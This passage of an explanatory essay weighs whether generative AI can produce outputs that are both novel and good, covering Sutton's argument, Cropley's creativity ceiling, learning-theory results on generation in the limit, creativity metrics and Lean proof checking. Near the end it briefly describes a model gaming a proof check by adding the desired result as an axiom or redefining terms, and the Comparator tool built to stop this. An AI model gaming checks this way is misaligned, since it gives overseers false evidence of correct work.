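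This exempts much of current AI. Sutton credits several systems with results that are both new and good, including the theorem prover AlphaProof, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, and AlphaGo, which played a famous and unexpected move in a match of Go. He also says some language models now have additions that take them beyond learning from examples, and that the limitation applies to models only to the extent that they lack such additions. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes his target as models that don't evaluate their own output at run time.

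Sutton holds that variation is always partly informed and partly blind, and that the blind part makes a result a discovery. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) offers some support. Giving a language model more information about a research task made its proposals less original, because separate attempts settled on the same familiar approaches. The paper also proves, under stated assumptions, that withholding information improves the best of a fixed number of proposals, but only if the more useful ideas are less closely tied to the task description. Blind variation does not have to be random. A commenter on *Lawful Creativity* points out that trying every neighbour of the current best solution in turn would work about as well as changing it at random.

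### Replies to Sutton

The talk makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The broad claim is that a purely imitative model never produces anything both new and good. The narrow claim is that such a model cannot discover things, because it cannot recognise which of its new outputs are good.

Taken literally, the broad claim that an output can be new or good but not both is false. Suppose a model writes down two random ten-digit numbers and adds them correctly using a rule it has learned. There are about 8 × 10^19 such pairs, so the resulting equation has almost certainly never appeared before. The equation is worthless, but it shows that one output can draw on both randomness, which made it new, and learning, which made it correct.

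Novelty doesn't need randomness either. The chess models in *Transcendence*, described in the previous section, outplayed the people they imitated only when there was very little randomness in how they chose moves. Chess games soon reach positions that aren't in any collection of records, so the models must often have chosen good moves in positions that were new to them.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fits awkwardly on Sutton's own list of exceptions. It learned mostly by supervised learning from structures that laboratories had already measured, and it predicts structures that nobody has measured. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, but it learned to do that from examples too.

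The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg replied to Sutton that training already shapes a model to produce new outputs that are good. If so, much of the evaluation happens during training, just as a practised musician can improvise a decent tune without first composing and rejecting others. This answers the broad claim but not the narrow one, because a model could produce good new outputs more often than chance and still be unable to identify them.

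François Fleuret, a machine learning researcher, made the different point that the probability distribution a model learns comes from people who had new ideas. A model that learned how such people respond to an unfamiliar problem might therefore respond well to the next one. This too bears only on the broad claim, and it depends on the model learning how people come up with ideas, not just the ideas themselves. The small models in OMEGA almost never found a new strategy, which is discouraging. People have also written down many bad new ideas, and a model that imitates everyone will imitate those too.

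A better objection to the narrow claim is that models trained on reasoning text evaluate as they write. People's written reasoning contains guesses, checks and corrections. A model that imitates it might try x = 1 in x² − 5x + 6 = 0, get 2 instead of 0, reject that guess, then try x = 2, get 0 and keep that guess. All of Sutton's steps occur within a single answer, and the model could have learned them from examples alone.

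Sutton could reply that imitated checking is unreliable, and it often is. For example, DeepSeek-R1 abandoned correct answers to OMEGA's problems. But scientists misjudge their own ideas too, so unreliable checking does not show that discovery is impossible. It supports a more modest claim, that a model with poor judgement of its own output needs help from something or someone with better judgement. I found no answer to that claim in any of the replies.

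Few leading systems now fit Sutton's description of pure imitation, since most have been trained with reinforcement learning and many can run programs or proof checkers. Their proofs of long-open conjectures, which a later section covers, refute the broad claim about generative AI and are what we would expect if the narrow one is true. Some people have responded by raising the standard. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a colleague's reaction to the news that AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Within a week, the colleague said that AI lacked genuine creativity because it had never posed a question as good as that one.

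### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, quantified a similar limit. In *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* (2025), he applied a standard definition of creativity, which requires a product to be both effective and novel, to the output of language models. He concluded that their creativity cannot exceed the boundary between amateur and professional human work. In a university news release (2025), he says that a skilled writer or artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, and that a language model never will.

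The calculation, as described by Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, rests on the probability *p* that a model gives to a continuation. Effectiveness is *p*, novelty is 1 − *p*, and creativity is their product:

C = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)².

The squared term is never negative, so C is at most 0.25, which it reaches at p = ½. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" fits well but is predictable. If its probability is 0.9, it scores 0.09. "Red wrench" is surprising but makes little sense, and with a probability of 0.01 it also scores low, at about 0.01.

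The algebra is correct, but it applies to any two quantities that add up to 1. If effectiveness and novelty can vary separately, their product can reach 1. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) also multiplies novelty by quality, but it scores quality with a task-specific function instead of the model's probability. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) describe a creative outcome as "implausible utility", meaning something useful that people would not have expected. Neither definition implies a ceiling of 0.25, so Cropley's result depends on whether *p* measures effectiveness and 1 − *p* measures novelty.

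Probability is a poor measure of effectiveness. It estimates how often a continuation would follow in text like the training data, so a common mistake can be very likely, as Sydney was in the earlier example about Australia's capital. When there are many good answers, they can each be unlikely. If someone asks for any whole number from 1 to 1,000 and a model picks evenly among them, each answer has a probability of 0.001, so the formula gives it an effectiveness of 0.001 even though it is a perfectly good answer. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on creative thinking, notes that people sometimes prefer unlikely alternatives that language models systematically avoid.

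The score also depends on how much text counts as a continuation. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* sets out the standard rule that a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If each token in a 50-token sentence has probability 0.9, every token counts as effective and hardly novel. But the whole sentence has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so by the same formula it is extremely novel and almost entirely ineffective. Any essay, good or bad, scores practically zero.

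Novelty to the model differs from novelty to readers. A model that has just worked through a new proof may assign a very high probability to the last line, although no reader has ever seen the result. It may also assign a very low probability to an ordinary telephone number. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) rejected measures of novelty to the model for agents because they depend on what is currently in the agent's memory. If an agent tries an approach, loses the record of it and later tries it again, the second attempt looks new. *GENIE* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring a text's novelty against an explicitly defined population of other texts.

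Even someone who accepts probabilities as measures can use different ones for novelty and effectiveness. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) argues that a good choice in writing is improbable without constraints such as plot and character, but nearly certain given all of them. Suppose a word has a 0.1% chance of appearing without those constraints and a 90% chance with them. Its novelty is then 0.999 and its effectiveness 0.9, which gives a score of 0.90.

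The comparison with people has another problem. If a reader estimated the probability of every word in a great novel, p(1 − p) would never exceed 0.25 there either. According to Dolan, Cropley's analysis allows human creators to be both extremely novel and extremely effective, but treats novelty and effectiveness as a trade-off in a model. If so, the boundary between amateurs and professionals on the human scale is of little use for interpreting a model's score, which follows a different rule.

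Dolan acknowledges that the formula simplifies the relation between novelty and effectiveness to a straight line and assumes ordinary sampling, without special prompts or human editing. It therefore leaves out selection, which several people raised in Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*. One of them, the technology executive James Lei, defined creativity as generation plus selection for a purpose. Dolan also mentions studies in which AI-written stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work, but a typical ranking doesn't show how good the best outputs can be. People do tend to rate more original ideas as less useful, with a correlation of −0.49 in *CreativityNeuro* (2026), though a correlation of that size leaves room for ideas that do well on both.

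### Varshney's limit theorems

Lav Varshney had already derived a more general trade-off in *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019). He kept quality and novelty separate and asked how much novelty a creator can achieve at a given level of quality. The answer is similar in form to the capacity–cost relationship in information theory, which gives the most information a channel can carry for a given average use of a resource, such as transmission power.

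To see how such a limit works, suppose a cook can make a stew with a novelty of 2 and a quality of 9, a curry with 8 and 9, or an experimental jelly with 9 and 5. If quality must average 9, the highest possible novelty is 8, from the curry. If quality may fall to 5, the jelly raises novelty to 9. Making the curry half the time and the jelly the other half gives an average novelty of 8.5 and an average quality of 7. Requiring higher quality can never increase the maximum novelty, because it only removes options. But the trade-off doesn't prevent a dish from being both new and good, since the curry scores 8 for novelty and 9 for quality.

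Varshney measures novelty by Bayesian surprise, which is how much a new item changes the distribution of existing ones. If a collection holds *n* items and someone adds one of an entirely new kind, the relative entropy from the old distribution to the new one is ln((n + 1)/n). That is about 0.095 for a collection of 10 and 0.001 for a collection of 1,000. Varshney found that the limit depends on how mature a field is, and these figures suggest why, since one more work changes a large body of work very little. He also extended the result to audiences with different tastes and to cases where the creator has to estimate quality from samples.

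Cropley's ceiling applies specifically to language models, whereas a University of Illinois project description says that Varshney wants limits for any creative system, whether human, machine or a mixture of the two. These limits therefore can't show that a model must fall short of a person. Finding out how close either comes to the limit would require measuring quality in the field concerned.

### Generating without knowing the rule

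Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked what examples alone can guarantee about new outputs. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings or numbers, and an output is valid if it belongs to the set. Suppose the hidden language consists of the positive multiples of some unknown whole number *k*, and the examples so far are 12, 18 and 30. Then *k* must divide all three, so it is 1, 2, 3 or 6. The number 24 is new, and it is certainly valid because it is a multiple of all four candidates. The number 20 is also new, but it is valid only if *k* is 1 or 2.

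A generator can thus produce valid new outputs without knowing *k*, by choosing something that every remaining candidate contains. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the set of such items the closure of the examples and compare it to a convex hull. If someone is thinking of a convex region and reveals some points in it, every point in their hull must also belong to the region, so interpolating between them is guaranteed to give a valid point.

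The guarantee comes from the list of candidates. If the list also included "all multiples of 6 except 24", the same three examples would no longer guarantee that 24 is safe. This is the same problem as the many curves through four points, with the list serving as the inductive bias.

Suppose a language can be the multiples of *k* together with any finite set of exceptions. Then 12, 18 and 30 might all be exceptions, so no new number is certain to be valid. A generator can still succeed eventually. One strategy from the paper adds the gap between the two largest numbers so far to the largest, which gives 42 after 18 and 30. This always works once every exception has appeared and the two largest examples are greater than all of them. The generator has then extrapolated correctly outside the closure, although it cannot determine when its answers became reliable.

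The main theorem covers every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An adversary chooses a language from the list and reveals its members one by one, in any order, as long as each eventually appears. The generator can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate language, but nobody tells it which candidate is the true one or whether its outputs are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm produces only new and valid strings after some finite number of examples.

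The obvious method, using the first candidate on the list that fits the examples, can get stuck on one that is too broad. If the list begins with k = 1, no example will ever contradict it, and the method may keep producing numbers such as 7 forever. The successful algorithm considers one more candidate at each step. A candidate is critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that fits, and the algorithm generates from the last critical one.

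If the candidates are listed in order of *k*, the algorithm considers only k = 1, 2 and 3 after three examples. The multiples of 2 lie inside those of 1, but the multiples of 3 don't lie inside those of 2, so the algorithm generates from the multiples of 2 and may be wrong. If the hidden rule is k = 6, the algorithm reaches it at the sixth step and makes no mistakes afterwards. In general, the true language becomes critical once the examples have ruled out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain it. Any critical candidate further down the list then lies inside the true language, so the algorithm can safely generate from it.

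Identifying the true language is much harder. For the multiples of *k* this is easy, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals *k*. But suppose the list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of that integer and every larger one. An adversary can count upwards from 0 until the learner guesses "everything from 0", then reveal −1 and continue upwards until it guesses "everything from −1", and so on. If the learner at some point never makes the next guess, the adversary keeps listing that set and the learner fails to identify it. If the learner always makes the next guess, the adversary ends up listing all the integers, and the learner never settles on that answer. Generating is trivial here, because any integer larger than the examples so far is valid. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 proved results showing that identification is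 impossible for many simple families of languages.

### Validity and breadth

The algorithm achieves validity by narrowing the set it generates from. In a family with exceptions, "12, 18, 30 and all multiples of 600" also fits the examples. If the hidden rule is k = 6, a generator using this set makes no mistakes but omits nearly all the valid numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early, overly broad outputs to hallucination and the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether every method must give up breadth in this way.

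The tradeoff mostly holds when a generator must cover the whole language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proved that a large class of generators, including next-token predictors, cannot combine validity with full coverage for most families of languages. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), this settled the open question for that class. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved a similar negative result in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), using their own definition of breadth. But partial breadth is possible. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later gave an algorithm whose valid outputs make up, in the long run, a definite fraction of the true language rather than a vanishing one.

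*On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that a generator can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list of languages if it also receives invalid strings labelled as such. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern for detecting errors. With valid examples alone, deciding whether a generator strays outside the true language is as hard as identifying that language, but labelled errors make it possible. These results come close to a mathematical version of Sutton's narrow claim. A system that learns only from good examples may learn to produce good new outputs and still have no general way to tell them from bad ones.

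The theory describes a setting very different from that of a real language model. It assumes that every example is valid, whereas training text contains many errors, and it allows any finite number of examples before the outputs become reliable. It also assumes that the generator can consult all earlier examples, though *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) relaxes this assumption. The theorem proves that a suitable algorithm exists but doesn't show that training a neural network finds one.

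Prompts weaken the guarantee further. For a finite list of languages, the generator needs only a fixed number of examples, which can be calculated in advance, but no fixed number is always enough if a user can choose how the output must begin. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a case with two languages. Both contain every string that begins with *a*, but one contains only the odd-length strings that begin with *b*, and the other only the even-length ones. An adversary can show a million strings that begin with *a* and then ask for one that begins with *b*, and the examples won't show whether its length should be odd or even.

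Validity is also a much weaker standard than the one Sutton has in mind. The number 24 is new and correct, but nobody would call it a discovery. The theorem refutes the idea that learning from examples can never yield anything both new and right. But it treats all valid strings as equally good, so it does not show whether a model will produce the few that anyone would want.

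## How to judge outputs unlike any that have been judged before

Some new outputs of language models are as easy to judge, in principle, as whether an unfamiliar number is a multiple of 6. A proof checker applies the same rules of logic to a proof that uses new ideas as to a textbook exercise. A formula for a room-temperature superconductor also has a clear standard, since the material either loses all electrical resistance at room temperature or it doesn't, though someone has to make it to find out.

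If a poem is in a style that nobody has tried, there may be no answer yet to whether it is good. Readers learned what makes a poem good from the poems they know, so a new style can leave them divided or without an opinion. More facts about the poem won't help, because readers can already see every word of it. The same can be true of a proposal that a scientific field should ask a different kind of question. The quality of such outputs is better described as undefined than as unknown, at least until people have formed a judgement.

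Many outputs have to be judged by more than one kind of standard. An experiment can test a hypothesis about a protein, but it can't show whether the hypothesis was interesting enough to justify paying for the experiment.

### Extending a concept past the cases that taught it

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer co-written by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, addresses a closely related problem. It defines concept extrapolation as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one. This ability is needed because concepts can break down as the world changes, which the primer calls model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AXRP podcast, gives two examples: extending the concept of mass to special relativity, and deciding whether a new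 combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

Mass shows how one concept can become several even when all the facts are known. In Newton's physics, an object has one mass, which measures how hard it is to accelerate in any direction. In special relativity, an object with a mass of 1 kilogram at rest, moving at 60% of the speed of light, resists a forward push as a 1.95-kilogram object would in Newton's physics, and a sideways push as a 1.25-kilogram object would. No experiment could show which of these three numbers Newton's word "mass" meant, because at everyday speeds they are practically equal. By convention, most physicists now use the word for the value at rest.

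People's values can split in the same way. Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* give the example of a Croatian, communist Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. This person could support Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia together until the federation broke up in the early 1990s. Their earlier views need not have determined which loyalty they would keep after that.

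Suppose every poem that a group of readers praised was short and rhymed, and every poem they disliked was long and unrhymed. Their verdicts fit "short poems are good" and "rhymed poems are good" equally well. A new poem that is short and rhymed meets both standards, just as 24 belonged to every candidate language in the previous section's example. A long rhymed poem meets only the second. We can ask the readers about it, but they may make up their minds on the spot, and they may disagree with one another. Goodman's puzzle about emeralds is different because, although the evidence doesn't show what colour the next emerald will be, anyone can wait and look.

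So an output can be new and still be judged. Every reasonable way of extending the old standard will reject gibberish and accept some new work. Quality is undefined only where those extensions disagree. In extreme cases, the concept being extended may stop making much sense. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, the introduction to a series of essays, gives the example of defining human beings in terms of quantum fields. It adds that key concepts have to be extended anyway, because training data are always insufficient, and that people can do this to a certain degree.

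A model trained to predict the readers' scores will still give the long rhymed poem a definite score. That score comes from the model's inductive bias, and testing the model on more of the old poems would not reveal a problem. This is one way a proxy score can stop tracking quality when developers optimise for it.

### Whether later events can supply the standard

One reply is that people can eventually judge a new kind of work, even if they can't at first. Part of the audience jeered at the first performance of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in 1913, but critics now rank it among the most important works of its century. People can also judge a research direction in hindsight, since one that led to a string of useful results was worth taking.

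This is often right, so "undefined" may apply only for a time. But a verdict that comes in thirty years can't help anyone choose among a thousand poems a model wrote this morning. Later critics have also grown up with the work they are judging. Stravinsky's music helped form the taste of the critics who now approve of it, and if orchestras had dropped the piece, critics might have developed a different taste. Judging an idea by its consequences has a similar weakness, because a good idea has no consequences if nobody takes it up.

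Standards can change over much shorter periods. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the same scientists rated the same research idea twice. The study distinguishes between scientists becoming stricter or more lenient overall and scientists changing how much weight they give to qualities such as originality and ease of implementation.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives AI agents the literature of a research area up to a fixed date, then compares their proposals with the papers researchers published afterwards. This is a reasonable test of whether agents share researchers' taste, but a poor test of unusual ideas, because an excellent proposal that no human group pursued would count as a miss and a fashionable but mediocre one as a hit.

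### Scoring originality and quality together

A measure of novelty alone gives nonsense high scores. The Divergent Association Task, a short creativity test designed for people, asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible and scores the average distance between them. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave the test to several families of language models and compared their answers with nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. No family beat the random nouns at any temperature. In a revised test, the words also had to relate to a given cue word. Smaller model families often did best on this version, while more advanced ones chose words that were more relevant but less varied.

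Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine the two qualities in one number. Originality, *o*, is the share of an output's *n*-grams (sequences of *n* words) that never occur in the model's training data. Quality, *q*, is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the output does the task. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean,

N = 2oq/(o + q).

The harmonic mean of originality and quality penalises an output that is strong on one measure and weak on the other. An output with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2 scores 0.36/1.1, or about 0.33, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. A plain average would reverse that ranking, at 0.55 and 0.5. Unlike Cropley's formula, the harmonic mean does not force one measure to fall as the other rises, so an output with 0.9 on both scores 0.9.

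Padmakumar and colleagues tested models with public training data on three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry to instructions, and solving a practical problem with household objects. The table shows average quality and originality for three versions of one model, OLMo, with originality measured using five-word sequences. The number in each name is the parameter count in billions, and "Instruct" marks the version with further training after pretraining (post-training).

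| Model | Story quality | Story originality | Poetry quality | Poetry originality | Tool-use quality | Tool-use originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The larger model wrote better stories and solutions than the smaller one, but they were about as original. In poetry, the gain was in originality. Post-training raised both quality and originality on all three tasks. An earlier study found that post-training makes text less original, but it compared outputs with a large sample of internet text instead of the model's own training data. Padmakumar and colleagues compared only one pair of models, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

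Changing how the software samples from a model achieved less. As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, outputs became steadily more original, but beyond some point quality fell faster than originality rose, so the combined score rose and then declined. The best temperature differed between tasks. Asking the model for rare but good answers, or forbidding it to reuse the main concepts of its earlier attempts, slightly raised the combined score for stories and poetry, though quality fell somewhat. Both methods lowered the combined score for household problems.

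The paper concludes that model text is less novel than human text. The best base model scored below each task's reference answers, by 8% for stories, 30% for poetry and 39% for tool use. But according to the paper's appendix, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, so the story comparison involves no human writing. In poetry, the post-trained model scored higher than the references.

The quality scores came from another model, GPT-4o, and their correlation with people's scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.62, depending on the task. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and have correlation *r*, the probability that they rank the same one of two outputs higher is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians. Here that is 68% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be good enough to compare averages over 250 outputs, because random errors mostly cancel, but it is a weak basis for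 picking the best single output. Systematic errors would not cancel, so if GPT-4o gives higher scores to the style of post-trained models, some of their advantage in the table is spurious.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, do without a separate judge. In its simplest form, their score is

s = log p(request | output) − log p(output | request).

The first term is high when a model could work out the request from the output, as it could from a recognisable sonnet. The second raises the score when the output is an improbable response to the request. A random string scores badly because nobody could infer the request from it. But the first term measures relevance more than merit, since a recognisable sonnet can still be dull, and a wrong solution may reveal what the problem was as clearly as a correct one.

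Another approach is to set a threshold for each quality and count the outputs that pass them all. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short guidance for each prompt and left the model that answers the prompt unchanged. On average, 22.8 of the 64 answers to each prompt differed from a set of reference answers and from one another, and were good according to a reward model. Two methods that trained the answering model directly averaged 16.4 and 7.6 such answers. For four commercial models that were not used to train the guidance model, the guidance increased the number of distinct answers by a factor of 4.5 to 10 without lowering their quality scores.

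These counts measure what is new to the model. Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Albalak and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to check whether an idea is new in history, except for a narrow set of problems with verifiable solutions, such as open conjectures in mathematics. They also argue that the gap between the two kinds of newness is shrinking as models learn more of what people know. That argument doesn't apply to their own measure, because an answer that a model rarely gives may be common in its training text.

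### What expert readers find creative

Counting unseen *n*-grams detects new wording, but the wording may not express a new idea or be a good phrase. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short passages closely. Half came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and two open models wrote the rest from summaries of the same stories. For each highlighted expression, the writers marked whether it made sense by itself, whether it fitted the passage, and whether it was original. An expression counted as creative if it passed all three tests.

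Among the quarter of expressions with the highest *n*-gram novelty, about 91% of the writers' judgements were "not creative", so using this measure to pick out creative phrases would usually fail. The figure covers human and machine writing together, and it is high partly because creative phrases are rare. The writers marked only 7% of all expressions as original. *N*-gram novelty is still somewhat informative, since an increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative.

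They would also miss many good ones. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average *n*-gram novelty, including one from a human author: "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored very high on *n*-gram novelty but did not fit its passage. In the open models' text, the more unusual an expression was, the less likely it was to fit. The researchers found no such relation in the human text.

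In a follow-up, the odds that an expression counted as creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human writers. But each model wrote only five passages, and the human writers had published in one of the world's most selective magazines. The result doesn't show how these models compare with ordinary writers or how later models would do.

The correlation of −0.49 between originality and usefulness, mentioned in the previous section, comes from a simpler task. In *CreativityNeuro*, six small open models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects such as a brick or a paperclip, and people rated the suggestions. The correlation between surprise and usefulness was even more negative, at −0.64. If the ratings follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.49 means that about 17% of suggestions are above average on both originality and usefulness, compared with 25% if the two were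 unrelated. Some of the conflict may come from the task, since most sensible uses for a brick are not unusual. Adjusting the models' weights to make the suggestions more original also made them less useful. A single mark for creativity could hide that loss, so it is safer to have any judge, human or model, rate originality and usefulness separately.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether models could do the writers' job. GPT-5 had an F1 score of about 41 out of 100 at finding the expressions that the writers had marked as original, compared with 10 for random picks. For expressions that did not fit their passage, it scored about 14, compared with 2 for random picks. No judge could reach 100, because the writers often disagreed with one another. In a separate set of passages, GPT-5's counts of original expressions helped predict which of two passages expert writers preferred, but its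 counts of ill-fitting ones did not. A model that chose among its own drafts this way would tend to keep the striking phrases and overlook the ones that don't belong, which is close to the weakness Sutton describes.

A model judge can also work in one field and fail in another. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected creative and uncreative examples in three fields and scored them with several automatic measures. The table below shows two of these measures, with the creative group first in each cell.

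| Comparison | *N*-gram originality (0 to 1) | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human plots and model-written plots | 0.72, 0.53 | 2.69, 2.02 |
| Unconventional and conventional solutions | 0.76, 0.75 | 3.02, 2.60 |
| Accepted and rejected research papers | 0.71, 0.71 | 2.84, 2.85 |

The *n*-gram measure separated the groups only for plots, where "creative" meant that a person had written the text, so it may have been detecting authorship. The model judge separated the groups for both plots and solutions, but it could not tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Acceptance is also a rough label for creativity, although the researchers matched the papers for soundness and presentation. More worryingly, when the judge evaluated the same item three times, its verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time.

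### How scientists rate research ideas

Research ideas are harder to judge than phrases because their value depends partly on facts nobody has established. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied on the people who knew most about each question to judge ideas. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each paper, and the researchers removed anything that revealed the paper's own hypothesis. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

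Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible. The author rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, and probability of being true, and also rated their own willingness to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

Models without a separate reasoning stage proposed hypotheses that closely resembled one another. Reasoning models proposed a wider range, but the study could not establish whether it was wider or narrower than the scientists' range. All the models proposed null hypotheses (that two things are unrelated, or that a treatment has no effect) less often than people did, and even people rarely proposed them. The researchers think this is because the published record contains few null results for a model to learn from.

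*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also found that models' ideas were narrower. It compared 11,683 ideas from published papers with ideas that models proposed after reading related work, and sorted both by the kind of research gap they addressed and the kind of method they used. The models' ideas fell into fewer patterns.

Bao and colleagues found that a hypothesis's probability of being true affected scientists' willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. The preference for probable hypotheses was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive. Scientists also favoured hypotheses similar to their own, which they rated as less novel but more probable. Bao and colleagues consider this a bias, but scientists who have just tested a hypothesis may have good reason to believe similar ones. Still, a system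 trained on these ratings would learn to propose safe ideas, and might give a low score to a surprising idea that later turned out to be right.

Three models then rated the hypotheses using the scientists' instructions. Their ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale, and none correlated with the scientists' ratings at more than 0.35 on any quality. These correlations are low, but experts often disagree with each other too. In a separate collection of 26,731 conference submissions, reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.34 by the formula above.

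The models did worse on a stricter test. They had to say which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher, so differences between fields or between generous and severe raters could not help them. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the literature, picked the more novel hypothesis only 43% of the time, perhaps because it often gave both nearly the same score. Established measures of novelty, such as *n*-gram counts and distance in meaning, also did about as well as guessing. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

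Training on the scientists' ratings helped a great deal. A model with 14 billion parameters learned to pick the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science, so the poor results don't reflect a permanent limit on models as judges of research. But the trained model learned what these scientists currently think. Bao and colleagues argue that novelty, feasibility and probability aren't fixed features of a hypothesis, because a field keeps revising how it judges them. They also warn that when one model rates another's ideas highly, the two may agree only because they were trained on similar text.

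### Ratings before and after the work

If we judge research ideas by experts' ratings, we can ask whether those ratings predict how good the finished research will be. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write and review ideas. Seventy-nine of them reviewed 49 ideas written by experts, 49 generated by a model, and 49 generated by a model and selected by an expert. The reviewers did not know which were which, and the study matched the ideas for topic and writing style. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

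In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas and wrote short papers on the results. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing the source of the ideas. The table shows how average ratings changed between the proposal and the finished project, as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| Rating | AI ideas | Human ideas |
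|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the projects were carried out, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, although this difference was not statistically significant. The people carrying out the projects made only about three changes to each, all to details of the experiments rather than to the proposed algorithms. Some projects based on AI ideas dropped a planned evaluation by human participants, but this explained only a small part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores.

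The reviewers of the proposals had to guess how the experiments would turn out, while the later reviewers could read the results. That explains the fall in effectiveness ratings, but the novelty ratings fell too, by about a point for the AI ideas and hardly at all for the human ones. Carrying out an idea doesn't make it more like earlier work, so either the finished papers made similarities easier to see, or the first reviewers had partly been rating how fresh the proposals sounded.

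The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models, but the lesson about expert judgment should last longer. Experts writing careful reviews overrated one group of ideas by nearly two points out of ten, and a model trained to agree with those reviews would learn the same mistake. Reviews of finished projects would be better training data, but each of these projects took a researcher more than 100 hours.

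## How often new outputs are right in mathematics, where proofs can be checked

Expert reviewers can overrate a research idea and not realize it until someone has spent weeks carrying it out. In mathematics, a proof checker can check whether many arguments are correct. Most of the computer-checked results below use Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are written as code.

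A Lean file can state a theorem and put the word "sorry" where the proof should be. A person or a model then replaces the placeholder with steps, each of which finishes the current goal or turns it into simpler ones. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks every step of the complete proof.

A reliable check matters most when correct proofs are rare. If 30 of 1,000 attempted proofs are right, a referee who catches 95% of the wrong ones will still accept about 49, so most of the accepted proofs will be wrong. Lean would accept only the 30, provided the model had written them as Lean code.

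A model that can run code might also cheat by adding the desired result as an axiom or redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this with a program named Comparator. It compiles each submission in isolation, requires the theorem and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

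### What a proof checker leaves open

The theorem in the code may not be the one people meant. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this while translating a conjecture can state a different one, and a proof of that statement leaves the original conjecture open.

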